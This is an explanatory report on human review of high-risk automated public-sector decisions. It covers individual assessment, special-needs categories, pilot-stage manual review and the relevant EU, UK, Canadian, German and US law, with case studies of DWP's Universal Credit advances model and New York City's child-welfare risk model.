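# Human review of high-risk automated decisions: individual assessment, special-needs categories and manual checks during pilots

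## The three forms of review and the terms they need

Public agencies use automated systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets police protection and whose file an investigator opens. Some apply fixed rules, while others are machine-learning models that estimate a probability from past cases. The **output** is the score, class, priority or proposed decision that the system produces for one case. Many agencies keep a person in the process because outputs can be wrong and because the law sometimes requires it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a minimum definition of human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

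Agencies review high-risk automated decisions in three main ways. They send the most serious outputs to an official for individual assessment, take some groups of people out of the standard automated process, and have staff check every case by hand while a system is being piloted.

### One request, from form to payment

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot pay their bills before the first payment arrives can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It describes how it screens them in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the system.

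A machine-learning model uses the details of the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a set level, called the **review threshold**, are rated high risk and go to a DWP employee, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines them before any money is paid. Requests below the threshold go through automatically, typically on the same day, unless another fraud control flags them. Claimants whose requests are declined can make another request or appeal in the ordinary way. DWP told MPs in a letter that its staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests after review over three years.

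A person can review an automated decision at three points, the earliest of which is before the system produces any output. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit, a caseworker may copy a household's wages incorrectly from a pay stub, and the error then affects every later calculation. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, separates such data-entry errors, which a second reader can find by comparing the entry with the document, from errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Even a careful reviewer will miss the undisclosed job if they work only from the file.

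The next opportunity for review comes after the system produces an output but before a decision is made, which is when the DWP employee reviews the case. Some US states have a similar step for food benefits: an experienced colleague checks the caseworker's preliminary decision before the state pays. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage the most consequential, since the reviewer can still stop an output before it takes effect. The last opportunity is the appeal, after the decision has taken effect.

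### What each practice is meant to catch

In an **individual assessment**, a person examines the facts of one case and may reach a different result from the system. It is meant to catch wrong decisions with severe consequences. One example is Michigan's automated fraud detection for unemployment benefits, which falsely accused thousands of recipients, some of whom reported fines as high as $100,000 (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024, *The Spectrum of AI Integration*). Few agencies have the resources for a thorough review of every case, so they reserve it for outputs with the most serious consequences. The EDPS's 2026 checklist on human intervention similarly favors more formal and robust oversight for high-risk processing and lighter approaches elsewhere.

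In an **override**, the reviewer replaces the output with another result. Some agencies permit only a **one-way override**, in which an official may, for example, raise a risk level but never lower it. Staff can then correct underestimates of risk but not overestimates.

A **special-needs category** is a group of people whose cases get separate rules or human handling because the standard route does not fit their circumstances. (The term is unrelated to the "special categories" of sensitive data in privacy law.) Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, has one for people with a progressive disease who can reasonably be expected to die within 12 months. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) fast-tracks their claims. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that 99% of these claims resulted in an award over the five years to April 2026, compared with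 43% of new claims under the normal rules. People decide PIP claims both inside and outside this category, but the same reasoning applies to automated systems.

Claimants aged 66 and over are one group that might need a special-needs category. They can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from an older benefit, and they made up 0.1% of the advance requests that DWP analysed. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports that the model referred their requests 49 times as often as those of claimants aged 35 to 44, yet staff were only about a quarter as likely to refuse the requests it referred. DWP warns that the sample is small, but the 55 to 65 group shows a milder form of the same pattern. The model referred their requests 2.8 times as often, and staff were 0.58 times as likely to refuse the ones it referred.

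A category only helps people whose circumstances the agency anticipated. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) argues that the designers of an automated system can never account for all circumstances. Agencies therefore also need an **exceptional-case route**, a procedure for setting aside the automated result in a single case when the tool does not fit the person. EDPS gives the examples of income records that conflict with what the claimant declared and of hardship without documents. It wants the system to alert an official in such cases but warns that many systems cannot reliably detect their own limits, which is a good reason to let claimants and caseworkers open the route too.

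**Full manual review** means that a person checks every case, flagged or not, usually during a pilot. It is meant to find faults in the system itself, such as a benefit rule that a programmer coded incorrectly. Unlike a caseworker's mistake, which affects one household, a coding mistake recurs in every case that meets the same conditions. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that its cause is harder to find and the resulting decisions are harder to contest. Individual assessment of the highest scores is a poor way to find a fault that gives serious cases low scores, because nobody opens those files.

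### Deciding, recommending and ordering a queue

How much a reviewer can change depends on how the system's output is used. A system decides if its output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. It recommends if it proposes a result that an official adopts or rejects. It orders a queue if its output determines only which cases officials look at, or in what sequence. One benefit can involve all three. For unemployment claims, Martin and colleagues describe uses ranging from grouping similar cases for scheduling, through preliminary decisions for a human adjudicator, to full automation. They argue that safeguards should grow with the system's autonomy.

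In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-benefit reviews, the risk scores only rank cases by the probability of a payment error. They don't show where in the file the error might be. Reviewers start at the top of the queue and continue until their time runs out. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, makes this limit a rule. Its system may rank households for human review, but it may not reject anyone. The rule is sensible, but it protects households less than it seems to when money or staff are short, because those at the bottom of an unfinished queue still get no aid.

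Recommendations are harder to classify, since the official may have little freedom in practice to reject them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that recommends whether people are eligible for benefits and leaves the final decision to a caseworker. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify in writing any departure from the recommendation. Disagreeing would then take more effort than agreeing. The EDPS treats a decision as automated in effect when the official accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

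One system can also leave the decision to a human for some people and not for others. DWP's advances model refers some requests to a human. DWP describes others as "approved automatically", and for those a low score is enough to release the money if no other fraud control raises a flag. DWP's statement that the model involves no automated decision-making and that a human always decides is therefore true only of the referred requests. Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) identifies this as a general difficulty with multi-stage processes: some people may get a fully automated outcome even though human input is adequate overall, and it is often unclear which step is "the decision".

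### Ten thousand cases

Most of the remaining terms can be defined from one small table of invented numbers. An agency receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are fraudulent, and its system flags 800 for review.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,160 | 9,200 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 640 flagged legitimate requests are **false positives**, and the 40 unflagged fraudulent ones are **false negatives**. The **base rate** is the share of all cases in which the outcome of concern occurs, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. **Sensitivity** is the share of cases with that outcome that the system flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct, here 160 out of 800, or 20%.

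So four-fifths of the system's flags are wrong, even though it finds four-fifths of the fraud. This happens because the base rate is low. Honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. If 10% of requests were fraudulent and the system's error rates for honest and dishonest claimants stayed the same, precision would rise to about 58%. This problem is not visible in overall accuracy. The system in the table is right about 93.2% of requests, while a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 98%.

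Real agencies report these quantities under other names. The "correct referrals" in DWP's fairness assessment measure precision, but a referral counts as correct whenever the employee refuses the advance, so a wrong refusal makes the model look better. DWP also divides the share of fraud among high-risk requests by the share in a random sample, and gets 2.9. (In the invented table, the ratio of precision to base rate is 10.) DWP says it combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" in that sample. Presumably it samples both groups at the same rate, or reweights them afterwards, because in a half-and-half sample the ratio could not exceed 2.

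False positives burden legitimate claimants even when the reviewer correctly clears them all. Those whom the advances model refers typically wait one day longer for their money, and the National Audit Office notes in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that groups referred too often are more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, so even though its referrals were right about equally often in both groups, a far larger share of non-UK nationals went through a check they did not need.

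Reviewers also make errors. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it has appeared in experiments even among experienced professionals. If reviewers uphold all 160 correct flags in the table and, because they trust the system, half of the 640 wrong ones, the agency refuses 480 requests, 320 of them from honest people. One remedy is **blind review**, in which reviewers assess a request without having seen the system's output. DWP comes close to this. Its employees receive no risk rating, do not learn that the model made the referral, and get randomly chosen requests mixed in with the high-risk ones.

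Better reviewers would not catch the 40 missed cases, because those cases never reach them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, argues that appointing competent people is not enough, because human oversight also depends on which outputs reach them. In normal operation, an agency that reviews only flagged cases can fill in the top row of the table but has to guess at the bottom one, so it does not know that it missed 40 cases. Full manual review during a pilot fills in both rows. After the pilot, a **random audit**, the manual checking of a random sample that includes unflagged cases, can keep the estimate up to date. The sample has to be large, because only one in every 230 unflagged cases is a missed one.

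### Review before the decision and appeal after it

Appeals are a poor substitute for these reviews because few people appeal when a decision is wrong. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, counted 4.2 million initial PIP decisions up to 2020. Claimants must ask DWP to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. They did so for 23% of the decisions, and DWP left the award unchanged in 81% of those cases. Only 379,630 claimants, or about 9% of the original total, went on to appeal, even though 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded.

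More recent figures look similar. For initial decisions after an assessment between 2021 and 2025, DWP reports that 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal and that tribunals overturned 3% of all initial decisions. Appeal statistics leave out wrong decisions that nobody challenged, so the 3% is not the error rate. The 67% also cannot be applied to people who did not appeal, since claimants with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. To challenge a decision, claimants have to know what they are entitled to and how the process works, and JUSTICE describes that process as daunting and difficult to navigate.

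Appeals also come late. Claimants who successfully challenge a benefit sanction should get their money back, but JUSTICE notes that this can take weeks or months, by which time they have already felt the effects. Delay is an even greater problem for an advance, which is meant to cover the weeks before the first payment, so a successful appeal after that date is of little use.

Some errors produce no complaint. Nobody appeals when a fraudulent payment goes through, for example. In a system that assesses danger, a false negative leaves someone without the protection they needed, and they may never learn that a low score was the reason.

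Better rules can strengthen appeals. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) rates the appeal procedures of six American systems on a scale from 0 to 3. An effective appeal earns a 2 if the agency suspends the sanction during the review, and a 3 if the state bears the costs of its errors. Suspension solves much of the timing problem, but only for people who appeal.

Appeals are still necessary when a person reviews a case before the decision, because reviewers make mistakes too. Martin and colleagues point out that in 2022 nearly half of all SNAP denials either rested on an incorrect decision by a human official or went out without proper notice.

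## What the law says a person must decide

The law seldom bans an agency from automating a decision. More often it attaches conditions to decisions that no person has really made, so whether those conditions apply depends on what counts as a person making the decision. An official might sign 200 benefit refusals a day, all recommended by a machine-learning model. In a working day of seven and a half hours, with no breaks and no other work, that leaves two minutes and 15 seconds for each refusal. Whether the official has decided these cases depends on the legal system and on what the official does in that time.

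### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 on court decisions. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so the open question about the 200 refusals is whether they are solely automated.

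The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The judgment treats the right in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects even people who never invoke it.

An agency may leave a decision entirely to a machine under three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. Public bodies will mostly need the third, and the regulation's preamble lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as possible purposes of such a law. The law can allow a first decision without human involvement, but it must contain safeguards. According to the CJEU, these include at least the applicant's right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and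 to challenge the decision. If the decision uses health data or other sensitive categories of data, as a disability benefit decision almost inevitably does, the agency also needs the applicant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

Unless an exception applies, the 200 refusals are lawful only if the official has a real part in deciding them. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, that part must be more than "a token gesture". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, quotes the guidelines' test that the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

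In its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority asks whether reviewers can get information that the algorithm lacks and whether they can correct or disregard the data it used. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the applicant has a protected address. People notice such things if they see the file and have time to think about it. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider anything beyond the algorithm's data. Review by an official who sees only a name, a score and a button would probably be inadequate for this reason alone, even if the official had an hour for each case.

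An Austrian court considered the controls around the reviewer as a whole. According to Shoosmiths, the controls that counted against a finding of solely automated processing were training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping, discussion of outcomes with the people concerned, a right to independent review, and moderation of decisions. The official's agency could manage the training and the records, but nobody can discuss 200 refusals a day with the applicants.

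In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the rules on informing people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed such decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

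### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused credit to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

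The CJEU rejected this division of labour. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score therefore played "a determining role", and producing it was itself a decision under Article 22. A narrower reading would have left a gap in borrowers' protection. SCHUFA could have explained the score but would not have had to, because it had made no decision, while the bank would have had to explain a score it had not calculated.

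Public agencies that buy scores, or get them from another department, should expect the same analysis. That analysis depends on how often the official departs from the recommendation, which can't be worked out from the 200 signatures alone. An official who signed 200 of 260 recommendations has not simply followed the score, but one who signed all 200 they received may have. The court set no percentage, and a low rate of disagreement could also mean that the model is good. If the agency calculates the score itself, there is no gap between two organisations to close, and the question is again whether the official's involvement is meaningful.

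### The AI Act's design duties

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, a product-safety law for AI, include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the main elements are that overseers should be aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias, and should be able, where appropriate, to disregard, override or stop an output. A separate article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

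None of these rules requires a person to make each decision. The strictest one covers remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For the 200 refusals, Article 14 would give the official a way to override the model and some knowledge of its weaknesses, but it would not give the official more time.

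The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, an EU agency's refusals are subject to the GDPR and national law.

### Britain's safeguards and where they stop

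The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and agencies may take such decisions on most legal grounds. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

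The safeguards in Article 22C require the agency to tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties cover favourable decisions too, since Article 22A requires only "a legal effect". The parallel rules for the police apply only if the effect is adverse.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that all four safeguards no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. An applicant is therefore worst off with a reviewer who does just enough to meet that test. If the official's two minutes count as meaningful involvement, the 200 applicants lose their rights under Article 22C and have to rely on the ordinary appeal.

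The Act gives little guidance on where that point lies. It names one factor, the extent to which the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Article 22D also allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations that settle whether a described type of case involves a person meaningfully. In principle, these regulations could treat the 200 signatures as meaningful involvement.

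The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An official who had that opportunity would meet the test even without using it.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Crick quotes its finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make involvement meaningful. The committee argues that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than simply adopt the system's result. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and the practical power to act on that view in the time available. An official with a daily target of 200 refusals would struggle to reach an objective view or to act on it.

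The finding is not law. The committee also called for an AI Bill and prior approval of high-risk systems, but the government made no commitments by its deadline for responding, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is still working on its own definition. It published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as draft guidance on 31 March, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on the subject as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

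Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that, under the draft, systems fall outside the provisions if they only apply rules a human has already set, such as which types of payment card to accept. If the ICO applied this to coded benefit rules, a programmer's mistake could deny benefits to thousands of people without giving any of them the Article 22C safeguards.

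The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, is more specific about reviewers. It recommends that they have a manageable caseload, enough time for each task, adequate training, and independence. It also recommends logging every override and the reasons for it, which would show whether reviewers ever disagree with the model.

Where a person is meaningfully involved, Huq looks to older administrative law to fill the gap. In the Tameside case of 1976, an education secretary ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for those schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could do so without the teachers' help. Lord Diplock held that a minister must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the legal question. Huq argues that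 an authority which relies on AI must likewise find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. If four-fifths of the model's flags were wrong, as in the invented example of 10,000 requests, an agency that had never measured this would have trouble showing that it knew enough to refuse a request.

The duty is easy to meet, however, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq cites, questions whether this test is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the standard can adapt, because information about the system becomes more central as the authority relies more on the system.

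### Rules that fix which cases a person sees

Canada comes closest to directly requiring a person to decide. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places each system on one of four levels. At levels I and II, where the effects are at most moderate and probably reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. Level III covers serious effects that are hard to reverse, and level IV covers very serious, irreversible ones. At both levels, a human must make the final decision, and people must also intervene at specific points in the process.

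Refusing a benefit to someone with no other income could plausibly reach level III. The 200 signatures would then satisfy the wording about the final decision, but perhaps not its purpose. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which a person looks at an automated result for three to five seconds and has then officially made the decision (testimony on openparliament.ca). At five seconds each, the official would finish all 200 refusals in under 17 minutes.

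Germany's tax law instead regulates how cases are selected for review. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code allows tax offices to use automated risk management systems to judge which returns need further checks. Officials must examine the cases the system picks out. The system must also select enough cases at random for a full examination, and officials must be able to choose further cases themselves. The authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its aims.

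An office that reviewed only a model's 200 daily recommendations would break these rules, even if it read each one carefully. Officials can find what the model misses by checking random cases, and they can act on their own suspicions by choosing other cases themselves. Section 155(4) allows fully automated tax assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can trigger human handling by writing in a dedicated field of the return, which gives them a simple way to flag an exceptional case.

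In the United States, the main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This holds whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an official's signature would not take a model outside the rules, unlike meaningful human involvement under Article 22.

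Federal agencies had a year to adopt the memorandum's minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer people remedies or appeals, and consult users and the public. The requirement to provide timely human review of adverse outcomes where appropriate is weaker than Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, but states run unemployment insurance and process food benefit claims.

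### What the law allows in a pilot

M-25-21 exempts pilots from the minimum practices, but a pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify and track it. The agency should give people proper notice and, where possible, a choice about taking part, and should still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for pre-deployment testing, since some faults only appear in real use. It is harder to defend for human oversight and appeals, because people need these most when nobody yet knows how often the system is wrong.

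Canada's directive covers systems in production but not those in test environments, so it excludes a trial run on old files but would seem to cover one that decides live applications. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Participants must normally give informed consent, the test may last six months and be extended once by another six, and the tester must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A benefits agency would find consent awkward, because applicants who need the money may not feel free to refuse.

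Article 22 of the GDPR and the British provisions contain no exception for pilots, so a refusal during a pilot counts as a decision like any other. If a person really examines every case, none of the decisions is solely automated. Once the agency stops reviewing every case, the unreviewed decisions become solely automated. By then, a UK agency must have the Article 22C safeguards ready, and an EU agency needs one of Article 22's exceptions.

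### The case against strict rules

Many people think the older European approach blocks useful automation. The law firm Travers Smith's briefing *UK's data protection reforms take effect* says automated decisions can be faster and more consistent, particularly at high volume. The UK government considered the previous rules too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary hurdles. The Dutch Data Protection Authority generally favours human intervention but notes that people may have biases that an algorithm does not have and may struggle to consider all the relevant factors at once.

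Proper review is also expensive. If examining a refusal properly takes half an hour, 200 refusals a day need 100 hours of work, or more than 13 officials instead of one. An agency that can't afford them can delay everyone's decision or keep a single official whose review is only nominal. Shoosmiths observes that the old British ban gave organisations an incentive to add human involvement so that their decisions would fall outside Article 22. That incentive has now gone for decisions that don't use sensitive data, so the relaxed rule may lead to fewer reviewers, both sham and real. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argues in a 2022 review of 41 oversight policies, which Crick summarises, that these policies often rely on people for checks that people cannot reliably perform, and may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

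These are good arguments against involving a person in every decision, but weaker ones for limiting human review to those who ask for it. If people requested review at the 23% rate at which claimants asked DWP to reconsider Personal Independence Payment decisions, a person would look again at about 46 of the 200 refusals and nobody would review the other 154. The true number of requests would probably be higher, because the 23% includes decisions that granted an award. Review on request is reasonable where the agency can quickly correct a mistake, but it is a poor substitute for a human decision where a refusal leaves someone without an income. Canada's four levels separate decisions in roughly this way.

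## Choosing which scores go to a person

Rules like Canada's classify whole systems by the harm a wrong decision can do. An agency also has to choose which of the thousands of cases scored by one system a person will review, and it does so by setting the review threshold.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, list most of the relevant factors, although they too apply them to whole systems. They ask how much weight the output carries relative to other evidence, how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong decision is, and whether anyone would notice the error in time. A bank's lending model has a strong influence on decisions with serious consequences, so a loan officer should keep the final say. A clinic's appointment scheduler rates much lower on both, so staff need only watch for anomalies. Kandikatla and Radeljić also suggest that fraud detection in finance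 may need only monitoring. That would be a bad guide for a benefits agency, as Michigan's false fraud accusations showed.

### When a review is worth its cost

For a single case, a review is worth doing if the loss it averts on average is greater than its cost:

**p × e × L > c**

Here *p* is the probability that the harm will occur if nobody reviews the case, *e* is the share of the harm that a review prevents, *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, and *c* is the cost of one review.

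Suppose a child-protection agency handles 60,000 cases a year, of which 60 end in severe harm. It has enough staff to review 3,600 cases, so it flags the 3,600 with the highest scores, which include 30 of the 60. The precision of its flags is 30 out of 3,600, or 0.83%, so 119 of every 120 flags are wrong. A flagged case is still more than eight times as likely as an average one to end in severe harm.

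If a review averts a fifth of the harm (*e* = 0.2) and costs $500, then *L* must exceed $500 ÷ (0.0083 × 0.2), or $300,000. In total, 3,600 reviews cost $1.8 million and prevent six severe outcomes, which also comes to $300,000 each. Most people would accept that price to save a child from death or permanent injury. No score could justify the same review for a $2,000 benefit overpayment, because even if the overpayment were certain, the review would save only $400.

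The value of *e* is usually the least reliable number in this calculation. If reviews avert 5% of the harm instead of 20%, the break-even loss rises to $1.2 million, and if they avert nothing, no loss is large enough to justify a review. The cost is also easy to underestimate. An extra review may bring a family more home visits and calls to the children's school, and if that burden is valued at another $500, the break-even loss doubles to $600,000.

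An agency cannot assume that a model's score is *p*, because many models produce scores that rank cases but are not probabilities. To convert a score to a probability, the agency can calculate the share of past cases with similar scores that ended in harm. If staff reviewed those cases, this share will be somewhat too low, because some of the reviews may have prevented harm.

### The last case admitted

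The $300,000 figure is an average over all 3,600 reviews, which makes it the wrong basis for a threshold. Moving the threshold adds or removes only the cases near it, and these have the lowest scores of any that staff review. The table, again with invented numbers, divides the 3,600 cases into six groups by rank.

| Rank by score | Severe outcomes | Precision | Loss needed to justify a review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
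| 1–600 | 12 | 2.00% | $125,000 |
| 601–1,200 | 7 | 1.17% | $214,000 |
| 1,201–1,800 | 5 | 0.83% | $300,000 |
| 1,801–2,400 | 3 | 0.50% | $500,000 |
| 2,401–3,000 | 2 | 0.33% | $750,000 |
| 3,001–3,600 | 1 | 0.17% | $1,500,000 |

If the agency puts the loss at $600,000, it should stop after 2,400 cases and spend the money elsewhere, because the last 1,200 reviews cost $600,000 and avert only $360,000 of harm. This holds even though the programme as a whole averts harm worth twice its cost.

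If the agency puts the loss from a severe harm at $3 million, a review is worthwhile for any case with at least a 1 in 1,200 chance of one. The lowest group in the table has a 1 in 600 chance, so each review in that group averts an average of $1,000 of harm and costs $500. The agency should review cases further down the list, but it doesn't have the staff. The threshold then depends on how many reviewers it has, and the gap between $1,000 and $500 is a reason to hire more.

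Ranking cases by *p* alone works only if *e* and *L* are similar across cases. Suppose one family has a 2% risk but already sees an experienced investigator every week, so a review would avert only 5% of the harm. Another has a 1% risk, but its investigator has missed two visits, so a review would avert 30%. Reviewing the second family would do three times as much good, although the first has twice the risk.

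### New York City's child-welfare model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) investigates reports of child abuse and neglect. Since May 2018 it has used a machine-learning model to choose which open investigations get a further review. Washington (2025) writes in *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* that ACS built the model in-house in response to the deaths of two children, with help from academics at two New York universities. VICE calls it the Severe Harm Predictive Model, while the city lists it as the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol tool.

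ACS can give only a small share of its investigations a second review. The Center for New York City Affairs' *Watching the Numbers 2025* (2025) counts 60,571 abuse and neglect reports in the 2024 fiscal year, of which investigators substantiated 22.6%. According to the city's annual disclosure, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the agency's quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of about 50,000 investigations a year, or 6%. This is consistent with the 200 or 300 reviews a month given in the internal documents used for The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*.

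The model scores every child in an active investigation on the tenth day, and each investigation gets the score of its highest-risk child. The unit reviews the investigations with the highest scores. ACS defines severe harm as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. This definition covers more than severe injuries, but abuse that nobody reports, or that an investigator does not substantiate, counts as no harm.

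The Markup found that the model used 279 variables. Some describe the family's history with the agency, such as previous injuries to a child, the number of calls about the child and their length in minutes. Others include the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, and the caretaker's physical and mental health. According to Defector, the variables also include the family's "financial resource management" and whether a parent suffered abuse as a child.

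Accounts of the training data differ. The Markup describes cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm. The city's disclosure for 2023, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2024), reports about 142,000 observations from investigations that closed between April 2014 and April 2016. By either account, families' scores in 2024 were based on patterns at least eight years old.

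ACS retrained the model in 2025 on about 815,000 observations from 2012 to 2022, partly because the agency's policies and practices had changed. ACS also began scoring families on CARES, a track for child-protection cases that it handles without a full investigation. It had tested the earlier version on investigations from the year after the training data, but tested the new one on a fifth of the 2012–2022 records. This is an easier test because it doesn't show how well the model performs after later changes.

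#### What the reviewers do

The quality assurance staff look for gaps in required documentation or practice. If they find any, they speak to the field office and follow up until it has dealt with them. A senior specialist may also hold an "action meeting" with the investigators and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. Marisa Kaufman, an ACS spokesperson, told The Markup that these steps can include interviews with relatives and other people who know the family, referrals to services, and consultations with family court lawyers or clinical experts.

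citymeetings.nyc's *Safeguards for reassessing cases and revising investigative thresholds* (2025) is a transcript in which Jess Dannhauser, then the ACS commissioner, told the city council that experienced specialists coach staff on the highest-risk cases, now including CARES cases. He did not mention the model, so this may be a separate programme.

Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. This should partly limit automation bias, but reviewers who know how the unit picks its cases know that each one ranks near the top. DWP mixes random requests in with the high-risk ones to deal with this problem. The city's disclosures describe nothing similar at ACS.

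#### Wrong flags and missing evidence

ACS acknowledged in an internal technical audit, which The Markup obtained, that the model's predictions about the hundreds of flagged cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", because very few cases end in severe harm.

That alone is a poor reason to abandon the model. In the invented example, the reviews can still be worthwhile even though nearly every flag is wrong. The audit also found that the model predicted harm in past cases more accurately than criteria ACS had chosen before, such as a child under one year old or a caretaker who had abused drugs or alcohol. Since the unit will review about 3,000 cases however it picks them, *p* should be compared with the results of those earlier criteria.

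However, it provides no information about *e*. ACS has not studied how the extra review affects case outcomes, including whether the child ends up in foster care. Kaufman said designing an experiment to test this was not feasible.

She has a point about the rarest harms. In the lowest group of the table, where 1 case in 600 ends in severe harm, a trial would need about 210,000 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction. But ACS's definition of severe harm probably covers many more cases than that. If 5% of unreviewed cases ended in substantiated abuse, about 6,700 cases in each arm would be enough, which is roughly the number the unit reviews in a little over two years.

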